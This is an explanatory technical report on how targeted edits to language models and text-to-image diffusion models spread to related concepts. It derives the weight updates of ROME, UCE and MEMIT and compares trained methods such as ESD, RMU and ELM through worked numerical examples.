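# How targeted edits spread to related concepts in image models and language models

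## Targeted edits and ripple effects: what the terms mean

A targeted edit is a change to a trained neural network that is meant to alter one fact, concept or subject and leave everything else as it was. Researchers developed such edits to correct outdated facts and to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a model without retraining it from scratch. An edit usually alters related things too, and these further changes are called ripple effects.

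Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, describe an edit to a language model that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. The edited model should now answer "Syria" when asked about his citizenship. On their account, it should also name Arabic as his main language, although the edit changed only his citizenship. Its answer about his year of birth should stay the same.

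Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) give the matching example for image models in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They erase "horse" from a model that draws pictures from written prompts. The edited model should no longer draw a horse when asked for one, but it should still draw a donkey. With one method they tried, the model could still draw donkeys, but it drew horses again when the prompt mentioned a jockey. A more aggressive method stopped the horses but spoiled the pictures of donkeys.

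The horse is the target of this edit, and the donkey is a neighbour, a related concept that the edit should leave intact. Experiments also need controls, which are unrelated concepts used for comparison. Wang and colleagues choose theirs from a short list that includes cactus, jellyfish and melon. If donkeys and jellyfish deteriorate equally, the edit has made the model worse at drawing in general, but if only donkeys deteriorate, the damage has something to do with their likeness to horses.

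### How the two kinds of model work

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token in the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the vectors from the layer below with numbers learned in training, called weights or parameters, and passes new vectors to the layer above. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For such a model, "knowing" DiCaprio's citizenship means giving a high probability to the right continuation of "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of".

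An activation is the vector a network computes at some layer for a given input. Unlike weights, activations change with each prompt.

A text-to-image diffusion model produces a picture by removing noise. In Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most research on erasure, an encoder first compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. The training procedure adds random noise to the latent, and a network called a U-Net learns to predict that noise by minimising

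$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e_p)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the latent after $t$ steps of added noise, $e_p$ the caption in numerical form and $\epsilon_\theta$ the U-Net's prediction. The expression is the average squared difference between the real noise and the predicted noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and at each step removes a little of the noise the U-Net predicts. Wang and colleagues use 50 steps. A decoder then expands the cleaned latent into a full image.

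A separate network called a text encoder converts the prompt into vectors that guide this process. Cross-attention layers inside the U-Net let each region of the unfinished picture draw on those vectors, giving more weight to the words that matter most for that region. Because the word "horse" influences the picture through these layers, many erasure methods edit them. Some newer models, such as FLUX, process text and image together in joint attention layers and have no separate cross-attention to edit.

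Text encoders often treat a prompt almost as an unordered bag of words, so "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" can together produce an image of a horse even if the prompt never mentions one. Erasing the concept of a horse therefore requires more than blocking the word "horse".

Activations in an image model depend on the prompt, the layer and the denoising step. In their main measurements, Wang and colleagues take the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net at step 25 and average it over positions in the image, which gives one vector per prompt.

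### Fact editing, concept erasure and unlearning

Fact editing changes a single stored fact in a language model. Researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (DiCaprio, citizenship, United States), and the edit replaces the object. In practice, according to *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), the edit changes the model's output for one prompt from an old answer to a new one. A successful edit should also produce the new answer however the user words the question, update facts that the edit entails, and leave neutral facts unchanged.

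Concept erasure changes what an image model draws without supplying a new fact. The model still has to draw something when a user asks for the erased object, so many methods choose a replacement. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces horse with deer, cat with dog and airplane with sky. Other researchers map the erased word to an empty prompt.

Whether an erasure worked has to be read off the pictures. Wang and colleagues write four sets of prompts for each target: direct prompts that name it, indirect prompts that supply only its usual surroundings, neighbour prompts and control prompts. An automatic classifier then assigns each picture one of 65 labels. A good erasure makes the target's label disappear for both direct and indirect prompts. For the neighbours they compute a preservation score,

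$$\mathrm{NP}(c) = \frac{1}{|N(c)|}\sum_{c' \in N(c)} \frac{\text{accuracy on } c' \text{ after the edit}}{\text{accuracy on } c' \text{ before the edit}}$$

where $N(c)$ is the set of neighbours of the target $c$. If the original model drew a recognisable donkey 80 times in 100 and the edited model does so 40 times, the donkey contributes 0.5. Dividing by the earlier accuracy keeps a concept that the model always drew badly from counting as a casualty. The same calculation on the controls gives a figure for general deterioration, and the gap between the two scores isolates the harm specific to neighbours.

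Unlearning removes a body of knowledge, for instance the parts of virology that would help someone build a weapon. (Usage varies, and Wang and colleagues also call concept erasure "unlearning".) It supplies no replacement answer, and it succeeds when the model can no longer answer. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual evaluation has a forget set of questions the model should now fail and a retain set it should still pass. The retain set usually comes from a general exam on unrelated subjects. A model could meet both requirements and still have lost much of what it could say about flu, vaccines or basic immunology, because neither set tests those related topics.

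### Two definitions of a ripple effect

The term has a narrow meaning and a broad one. The narrow one comes from Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They represent a model's knowledge as a collection of triples, $\mathcal{K} = \{(e_i, r_i, o_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$, and an edit as $\delta: (e, r, o) \rightarrow (e, r, o')$. The ripple effect is then a set of facts:

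$$\mathcal{R}(\delta) = \{\text{triples to add to, change in or delete from } \mathcal{K} \text{ so that it fits the world after } \delta\}$$

If Lionel Messi moves to a new team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may also have to change. An edit's severity, $|\mathcal{R}(\delta)|$, is the number of other facts that have to change because of it. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also moves the Colosseum and changes the language people speak in the city. Giving the musician Prince one more sibling has a much smaller effect.

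Cohen and colleagues cannot list every consequence of an edit, so they test facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. Four of their six tests check that the edit carries over to the facts it should affect. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling, and the edit should hold when a prompt uses Prince's full name. The other two tests check that the model preserves facts the edit should not affect, such as who Prince's mother and existing siblings are.

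Rinberg and colleagues start from the change in a model's performance. Let $\theta$ be the model before the edit, $\theta'$ the model after it, and $U(\theta, c)$ the model's score on questions about a concept $c$. The change on that concept is

$$\Delta_U(\theta, \theta')(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c)$$

so a positive number means a loss. The ripple effect of an edit aimed at $c$ is the average of this change over all concepts $c'$ at a given semantic distance $x$ from it:

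$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' \sim \mathcal{K}\,\mid\, d(c, c') = x}\left[\Delta_U(\theta, \theta')(c')\right]$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{K}$ is a collection of concepts, and $d$ is any reasonable measure of how far apart two of them are. In their main results, Rinberg and colleagues measure distance by turning Wikipedia articles into vectors and comparing the vectors' directions. If the original model answers 70% of questions correctly on topics at some distance from anthrax, and the edited model answers 55% correctly, the ripple effect at that distance is 0.15. Repeating the calculation at every distance gives a curve.

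The narrow definition covers the changes that ought to follow from an edit, which one can list without running the edited model. It omits changes that nobody expected. The broad definition covers the changes that actually occur, so it omits any that should have occurred but didn't.

The narrow definition excludes harm to facts that have no logical relation to the edit. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of two researchers whose work is unrelated but whose names often appear together in the training text. Unlearning one may suppress the other, but tracing logical consequences would not lead anyone to check for this. The two tests for what should stay unchanged help only with facts close to the edit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not check whether changing the capital of France alters the population the model gives for Poland. The definition is also less useful for unlearning,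 which adds no new fact to draw consequences from.

The broad definition covers all of this, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If DiCaprio's language correctly switches to Arabic but the exam still counts English as the right answer, the formula records a loss. Rinberg and colleagues describe a ripple effect in words as an *unintended* change, but the formula doesn't separate intended changes from unintended ones. Averaging can also hide changes, since a gain on one topic cancels a loss on another at the same distance.

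The curve also depends heavily on the distance measure. When Rinberg and colleagues rank Wikipedia articles by closeness to Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, the nearest article is about a music album of that name, and the seventh is about the colour orange. The curve is more reliable as an average over hundreds of topics than for any single topic.

### Propagation and collateral damage

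To compare the two kinds of model, this report uses "ripple effect" for any change beyond the target, wanted or unwanted. Propagation is a wanted change to something that follows from the edit, while collateral damage is an unwanted change to something that should have stayed the same. In the opening examples, Arabic is propagation and the spoiled donkey is collateral damage.

Some errors fit neither category. Qin and colleagues found that an edited model tends to answer "Syria" even when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. The edit should have changed his language, but the new answer is not a language. This is a failure of propagation, though a check that looked only for a change from "English" would count it as a success.

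In language models, it is often impossible to say what follows from an edit. Hase and colleagues give the example of an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which does not settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Simpler edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address is still unknown. Even the Arabic example is less certain than it looks, because an American actor who took Syrian citizenship would presumably go on speaking English.

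In image models, the corresponding question is how far a concept extends, such as whether erasing "cat" should also remove kittens or lynxes. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) arranges concepts in a tree, where an erasure should remove the target and everything beneath it while preserving the rest. Erasing "vehicle" should remove cars and red cars, while erasing "car" should remove red cars but not buses. By this rule, erasing "cat" should remove kittens, since they are young cats. It should remove lynxes only if "cat" in the tree means the cat family rather than the household pet.

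Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, asked a language model for paraphrases of each target, which should vanish with it, and for similar concepts, which should survive. Kitten came out as a paraphrase and lynx as a similar concept. Wang and colleagues selected neighbours by how close their activations lie to the target's, from a list of plausible candidates, and every concept that passed counts as something to preserve. Kitten and lynx both passed. The two studies disagree about several other animals as well:

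| Erased concept | Related concept | Amara and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | kitten | should vanish | should survive |
| cat | lynx | should survive | should survive |
| dog | puppy, beagle | should vanish | should survive |
| bear | grizzly, polar bear | should vanish | should survive |
| bear | panda | should survive | should survive |
| horse | donkey, mule | should survive | should survive |

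The donkey is an easy case because a donkey is not a kind of horse. The disagreements are all about kinds of the target or its young, and whether the edit should affect those depends on its purpose. Someone who wants no dogs in a model's pictures wants no beagles either. How close the activations are cannot determine whether an edit should spread, because a beagle's activations would be close to a dog's whatever the editor intended.

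The choice changes the scores. The five neighbours that Wang and colleagues use for "dog" are all dogs: puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. They would give a neighbour preservation score of zero to a method that removed every kind of dog and harmed nothing else. Amara and colleagues would count the removal of puppies and beagles in the method's favour.

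## How an edit is written into the weights, and why it reaches other concepts

Each weight matrix in a network helps to process thousands of concepts, so there is no separate set of beagle weights that an editor could leave alone while removing dogs. For the simplest edits, one can calculate exactly how much changing a matrix for one concept alters its output for another.

Take a single matrix $W$ inside the model. A vector $k$ enters it, and the layer returns the vector $Wk$. Researchers who edit models call $k$ the key and $Wk$ the value, and they treat the layer as a memory. The key for "Leonardo DiCaprio" goes in, and a value carrying facts about him comes out. The layer is linear, so if one key is a mixture of two others, its value is the same mixture of their values:

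$$k = 0.8a + 0.6b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wk = 0.8\,Wa + 0.6\,Wb$$

An edit to $W$ that changes the value of $a$ must therefore also change the value of $k$, unless the value of $b$ shifts to compensate.

In language models, researchers usually edit a matrix in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-step network inside each layer. The first step produces the key, and the edited matrix, $W$, performs the second step. In image models, they edit the cross-attention matrices, which take as input a vector representing a word in the prompt. In the literature on attention, "key" and "value" refer to the outputs of two of these matrices. Here, the key is the word's vector, and a value is the output of either matrix.

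### ROME: changing one fact in a language model

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME changes one matrix in a middle layer, and they used causal tracing to choose the layer. The edit needs a key $k_*$ for the subject and a new value $v_*$.

They find the key by placing the subject's name after 50 short random texts, running each through the model, and averaging the vectors that enter $W$ at the last token of the name. They find the value by using gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the vector replaces the layer's normal output. For DiCaprio, this vector should make "Syria" the likely continuation of "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of". A second term in the search penalises changes in how the model continues "Leonardo DiCaprio is a", so that the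 edit does not change what kind of entity the model represents him as.

The remaining problem is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

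$$W K K^{T} = V K^{T}$$

They then minimise $\tfrac12\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2$ subject to the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^{T} = V K^{T} + \Lambda k_*^{T}$$

Write $C = KK^{T}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{T}$, so

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\, k_*^{T} C^{-1}$$

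Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and requiring the result to equal $v_*$ fixes the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The effect on any other key $k$ follows by multiplying the new matrix by $k$:

$$\hat W k - W k = (v_* - W k_*)\;\frac{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the requested change to the target key's value. The edit changes every other key's value by the same vector multiplied by a number, which we can call that key's share. The target's share is 1. If another key's share is 0, its value doesn't change, and if its share is negative, its value moves in the opposite direction.

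The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, up to a scale factor that cancels out of the fraction. The keys from training are unavailable, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the share would measure how far $k$ points in the direction of $k_*$. The real $C$ is large in directions where many keys have large components, and its inverse reduces how much those directions count towards the share. If the keys of all famous people have a large component in common, that component contributes little to the share, and the edit acts mainly through the part of DiCaprio's key that differs from the others.

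The derivation does not need to assume that $W$ is a perfect least-squares fit, because minimising $\lVert(\hat W - W)K\rVert^2$ under the same constraint gives the same update. ROME therefore writes in the new fact with the smallest total squared change to the layer's outputs on ordinary text.

The formula helps explain the odd errors that Qin and colleagues saw in edited models. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of "Leonardo DiCaprio" cannot depend on the words that come next. The key is therefore the same whether the rest of the prompt is about his citizenship, his language or his year of birth. In all three cases, the edited layer outputs almost the full new value, and later layers have to extract the relevant information from it. The search chose that value to produce "Syria", so it is unsurprising that the model sometimes answers "Syria"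 when the question is about language.

Facts that follow logically from an edit can have almost no overlap with it. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits, because their keys belong to different subjects and the calculation doesn't account for logical relations. Similarly, an edit that gives Prince a new sibling changes the value at Prince's key, but the model uses a different key when asked who the new sibling's siblings are.

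An edit should instead harm subjects whose keys resemble the target's. Meng and colleagues based their own test on this expectation. When an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, they check other things in Paris, such as the Louvre, because the model represents them similarly to the Eiffel Tower and the edit is more likely to move them too.

### Unified Concept Editing: the same calculation for images

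*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, UCE, that edits the cross-attention matrices of Stable Diffusion in under a minute, without training. To erase an artist's style, UCE makes the artist's name produce the output that the word "art" produced before the edit. If $k_*$ is the vector for the name, $k_{\text{art}}$ the vector for "art" and $W$ a matrix before the edit, the new output for $k_*$ is $v_* = Wk_{\text{art}}$. When a concept has several tokens, UCE lines up the last token of each phrase.

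The editor also lists concepts to preserve, with keys $k_j$. For a single target, UCE minimises

$$\lVert \hat W k_* - v_*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j}\lVert \hat W k_j - W k_j\rVert^2$$

Write $C_P = \sum_j k_j k_j^{T}$ and $\Delta = \hat W - W$. Setting the derivative to zero and collecting terms gives

$$\Delta\,(C_P + k_* k_*^{T}) = (v_* - W k_*)\,k_*^{T}$$

A standard identity for the inverse of a matrix plus a rank-one term (the Sherman–Morrison formula) turns this into an expression for the change at any key:

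$$\hat W k - W k = (v_* - W k_*)\;\frac{k_*^{T} C_P^{-1} k}{1 + k_*^{T} C_P^{-1} k_*}$$

This is the ROME formula with the preserved concepts in place of the covariance of ordinary text and an extra 1 in the denominator. The extra 1 appears because UCE only penalises error at the target, whereas ROME requires an exact match there. If $q = k_*^{T}C_P^{-1}k_*$, the target receives $q/(1+q)$ of the requested change, which is always less than the full amount. If the two methods use the same matrix, the ratio of a neighbour's change to the target's is the same in both.

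The inverse exists only if the preserved keys cover every direction in the space. To guarantee this, Gandikota and colleagues add a small amount of protection along every coordinate axis by adding $\lambda$ times the identity matrix to $C_P$. A concept that is missing from the list and unlike anything on it has only this general protection. If the editor lists no concepts, the method becomes equivalent to an older one called TIME, which protects every direction equally. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

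For language models, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, had already replaced ROME's strict constraint with a penalty so that they could insert thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, stacks the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the requested changes in a matrix $R$, and computes

$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{T}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight, typically about 15,000. For a single fact, this formula has the same form as UCE's. Gandikota and colleagues show in an appendix that UCE reduces to it when the preserved list covers most of what the model has learned.

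MEMIT also divides the change among several layers, six of them in the model GPT-J. It edits them from lowest to highest and recomputes the keys after each edit, because changing one layer alters the vectors that reach the next. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same procedure to language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. UCE doesn't need to recompute the keys because it leaves the text encoder unchanged, so every cross-attention layer still receives the same key for each word.

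Key overlap may explain both failures that Wang and colleagues saw when they erased "horse". The key for "donkey" is close to the key for "horse", so "donkey" receives much of the change. The key for "jockey" may be far from the key for "horse", so an edit aimed at the word "horse" can leave "jockey" almost untouched.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Let the target's key be $(1, 0)$, the neighbour's $n = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the control's $(0, 1)$. All three have length 1. The neighbour's key points mostly in the same direction as the target's, and the control's key is at right angles to the target's.

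When $C$ is the identity, the ROME formula reduces to the dot product with the target. The neighbour receives 0.80 of the change and the control receives 0.

Now suppose the editor tries to protect the neighbour by counting it heavily in the covariance, with $C = I + 9nn^{T}$. Since $n$ has length 1, the inverse is $C^{-1} = I - 0.9\,nn^{T}$, and

$$C^{-1}k_* = (1, 0) - 0.72\,(0.8, 0.6) = (0.424, -0.432)$$

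Each share is a concept's overlap divided by the target's own overlap, 0.424. The neighbour's overlap is $0.8 \times 0.424 - 0.6 \times 0.432 = 0.08$, so its share falls to $0.08/0.424 = 0.19$. The control's share is $-0.432/0.424 = -1.02$. The control, which the first edit did not move, now moves slightly further than the target, in the opposite direction.

This happens because a rank-one edit uses a single vector $u$ to set every key's share of the change, $u^{T}k$. The target's share must be 1, which fixes the first coordinate of $u$ at 1. The neighbour's share is then $0.8 + 0.6u_2$, which falls below 0.8 only if $u_2$ is negative. But $u_2$ is also the control's share, so reducing the neighbour's share to zero would give the control a share of about $-1.33$.

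Protecting both the neighbour and the control doesn't solve the problem, because the target's key is a weighted sum of theirs: $(1,0) = 1.25\,n - 0.75\,(0,1)$. If their values stayed fixed, the target's value would too. The table gives the shares for both methods, including a third case that also protects the control, with the same weight as the neighbour.

| What the matrix protects | Method | Target | Neighbour | Control |
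|---|---|---|---|---|
| all directions equally | ROME | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| all directions equally | UCE | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| neighbour more strongly | ROME | 1 | 0.19 | −1.02 |
| neighbour more strongly | UCE | 0.30 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| neighbour and control more strongly | ROME | 1 | 0.60 | −0.33 |
| neighbour and control more strongly | UCE | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

ROME always completes the edit, and the other concepts bear the cost. With UCE, much of the cost takes the form of a weaker erasure. In the last row, both bystanders are almost safe because the edit has hardly happened. (The example exaggerates this by using short keys. Doubling the length of the target's key quadruples $q$, and with a large $q$ UCE behaves much like ROME.)

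A third dimension removes the conflict. If the neighbour is at $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ and the control stays on the second axis, at $(0, 1, 0)$, the same weighting again lowers the neighbour's share to 0.19, but the compensating shift now falls on the third axis. The control has no component there, so its share stays at 0. In general, an edit can spare a set of concepts completely as long as the target's key is not a mixture of their keys. Some methods use null-space constraints to enforce this exactly.

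Extra dimensions also dilute the compensating shift. If $d$ is the distance from the target's key to the nearest mixture of the protected keys, the shortest $u$ that fully edits the target and leaves the protected keys unchanged has length $1/d$. Here $d$ is 0.6, so the length is 1.67. A key of length 1 pointing in a random direction would typically have a share of about 1.2 in two dimensions, but only about 0.06 in the 768 dimensions of the text vectors in early versions of Stable Diffusion. Protecting a closer neighbour requires a longer $u$, nearly twice as long if the neighbour's dot product with the target were 0.95 instead of 0.8.

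Real keys don't point in random directions, and there are far more concepts than dimensions, so eventually there is no room to edit more concepts without changing others. Gandikota and colleagues erased some artists from a list of 1,000 while preserving all the others. They used CLIP, an automatic score, to measure how well the model's pictures still matched ordinary captions. The score was 31.3 for the original model, 30.1 after 100 erasures and 21.1 after 500. When they erased only ten artists, preserving at least 500 others left artists on neither list almost unchanged. Judging from the formula, the keys of 500 artists probably cover most of the directions in which artists' keys lie, so protecting them protects the rest too.

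*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) extends the calculation to a long series of edits to a language model. Each edit adds an interference term that depends on how much the representations of different pieces of knowledge overlap. If the representations were all at right angles, every term would be zero and the model could be edited indefinitely without loss. Because they overlap, the terms accumulate until the model starts to lose knowledge.

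### ESD: training an image model to steer away from a concept

Many methods find the final weights by gradient descent rather than from a formula. They adjust the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the most common of these methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs the name of the concept but no training images.

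ESD starts from a change to the probabilities of pictures. If $P_0(x)$ is the original model's probability of producing picture $x$, and $P_0(c \mid x)$ the probability that the picture shows concept $c$, the edited model should follow

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Pictures that probably show a horse become less likely, and $\eta$ sets how much less. Diffusion models work with predictions of noise, so the method translates this aim into a target for those predictions. With $\epsilon_0$ for the frozen original, $\epsilon_\theta$ for the copy in training and $\varnothing$ for an empty prompt, the loss is

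$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \Big(\epsilon_0(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]\Big)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the change that the word "horse" makes to the original model's prediction. Image generators normally add a multiple of this change to make the image fit the prompt, but ESD trains the copy to subtract it.

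In each training step, the copy first partly draws a horse, which gives an unfinished latent $z_t$. The frozen model then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the prompt "horse" and once with an empty prompt. The program combines the two predictions into the target above and adjusts the copy's weights to bring the copy's prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues take 1,000 such steps.

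The loss has no term for donkeys or anything else the model should keep, a limitation that *CRCE* (2025) also points out. Only the closeness of the final weights to the original ones protects other concepts. In a single linear layer, the gradient of $\tfrac12\lVert Wk_* - v_*\rVert^2$ is $(Wk_* - v_*)k_*^{T}$, so every step changes each row of $W$ by a multiple of $k_*^{T}$. Plain gradient descent therefore ends at exactly the ROME solution with $C = I$, the case in which the neighbour received 0.80.

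How the damage spreads also depends on which weights the training can change. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, it disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles changed very little. With ESD-u, aspects of his style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles. The difference comes from key overlap. In cross-attention, the keys come from the words of the prompt, so "Van Gogh" and "Monet" have different keys. The other layers receive features of the unfinished picture, and two paintings with similar brushwork have similar features whatever the prompt. ESD-u's broader effect is useful for removing nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

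### RMU: scrambling a language model's activations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) aims at a whole field of knowledge. It comes from work on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, use to stand in for dangerous knowledge. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

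$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\lVert h_\theta(x_F) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\lVert h_\theta(x_R) - h_0(x_R)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $h_0(x)$ is the activation at the same layer of the frozen original. The texts $x_F$ come from the field to forget, and the texts $x_R$ come from material to retain. The unit vector $u$ points in a random direction chosen once at the start, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants.

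At each step, the program runs a dangerous text and a harmless text through the model, then adjusts the weights so that the dangerous text's activation moves towards $cu$ and the harmless text's activation stays where it was. After enough steps, a question about anthrax produces roughly the same meaningless vector as any other dangerous question. Dang and colleagues argue that the later layers, working from this vector, give nearly random scores to the possible next words, so the model answers wrongly or in nonsense. The method works poorly if the chosen layer's normal activations are longer than $c$, which is common in the middle and later layers.

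Li and colleagues also describe a variant, CUT, that uses a more meaningful direction. They take the activation for "You are a novice at" a dangerous subject, subtract the activation for "You are an expert at" the same subject, and push the activations for dangerous texts along the difference. They found it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and train that layer and the two below it.

The retain term serves the same purpose as the preserved concepts in UCE, so the choice of texts matters. Li and colleagues collected harmless texts on biology and computing but got better results with general Wikipedia text, because the related texts tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. With the Wikipedia text, CUT preserved most of the model's knowledge of college biology and computer science, but the model's knowledge of virology and computer security dropped sharply. General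 text gives little specific protection to the subjects closest to the target. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticizes RMU's forget term for disturbing the whole activation without distinguishing the features that carry dangerous knowledge from those it shares with harmless knowledge.

### ELM: imitating a novice

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, carried the idea behind ESD over to text. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), specifies what the edited model should write instead of scrambling its activations. Let $c_-$ be an introduction such as "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons", and $c_+$ one that attributes the text to a novice. For each next token $x_t$ after the preceding text $x_{<t}$, the desired probability is

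$$P^{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P_0(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P_0(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose the next word is either a correct technical term, with an original probability of 0.6, or a vague one, with 0.4. The expert introduction changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice introduction changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. With $\eta = 1$, the technical term gets a weight of $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$ and the vague one $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.09 and 0.91. Where expert and novice would write the same word, as in most grammar, the ratio is 1 and the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged.

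Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELM}} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}$$

The erase loss uses cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities, to compare the model's predictions on dangerous texts with the novice-like predictions. The retain loss compares the model's predictions on harmless texts with the original model's. For the fluency loss, the program uses the formula to write continuations of dangerous prompts, then trains the model on those continuations. Larger models stayed fluent without the fluency loss.

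The edit changes the weights through low-rank adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a matrix $W$ in an early layer. ROME's update is an adapter of rank one, the lowest possible, and is computed with a formula instead of learned.

On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, ELM and RMU removed about equally much knowledge of biological weapons, and ELM's text on the subject scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency. On two Llama 3 models, RMU scored slightly or clearly higher for fluency but removed much less knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues write that they added the retain loss because knowledge in language models is often entangled. They describe the retained texts both as "related but safe" and as unrelated to the erased concept. The UCE calculation suggests that these two choices would have very different effects, because unrelated texts do little to protect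 neighbouring concepts.

### What the calculation can explain about trained edits

ESD, RMU and ELM change many layers over hundreds or thousands of steps, so no short formula gives the result. For a single small step, though, there is a close counterpart to the share. Let $\theta$ be all the weights in training, $L$ the loss of the edit, and $\gamma$ the size of the step. Let $f$ be anything else one cares about, such as the log-probability of a correct answer on another topic. The step changes the weights to $\theta - \gamma\nabla L$, and to first order

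$$f(\theta - \gamma\nabla L) - f(\theta) \approx -\gamma\,\nabla f \cdot \nabla L$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, the step does not change $f$. The closer they are to pointing in the same or opposite directions, the more $f$ changes. GradSim, Qin and colleagues' predictor of ripple effects, uses this similarity between gradients.

In a single matrix, the gradient for the target has the form $g_* k_*^{T}$, where $g_*$ records how the loss depends on the layer's output. The gradient of $f$ has the form $g k^{T}$, and the dot product splits into two factors:

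$$\nabla f \cdot \nabla L = (g^{T} g_*)\,(k^{T} k_*)$$

The second factor is the key overlap described earlier. The first measures whether the other answer depends on the same part of the layer's output that the edit changes. It explains how an edit could change DiCaprio's citizenship without changing his year of birth, even though both questions have the same key, if the two answers depend on different parts of the output. For a whole network, the total is the sum of these products over all the layers being trained and all the positions in the text.

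Plain gradient descent preserves part of this structure however long it runs. Each step adds terms of the form $gk^{T}$ to a matrix, so the total change affects another concept according to how much that concept's key overlaps with all the keys used in training. But these keys change during training, because the layers below are changing too. Many programs, including ESD's, also use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the dot product is only a rough guide even for the first step.

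The protection that $C$ provides carries over less well to RMU and ELM, which use retain losses instead. The edited model starts out identical to the original, so these losses are at their minimum, their gradients are zero, and they don't affect the first training step. They begin to limit damage only after the model has become worse on the retained texts, and they don't limit damage that doesn't show up there. ROME and UCE account for the effect on every listed key before they change any weights.

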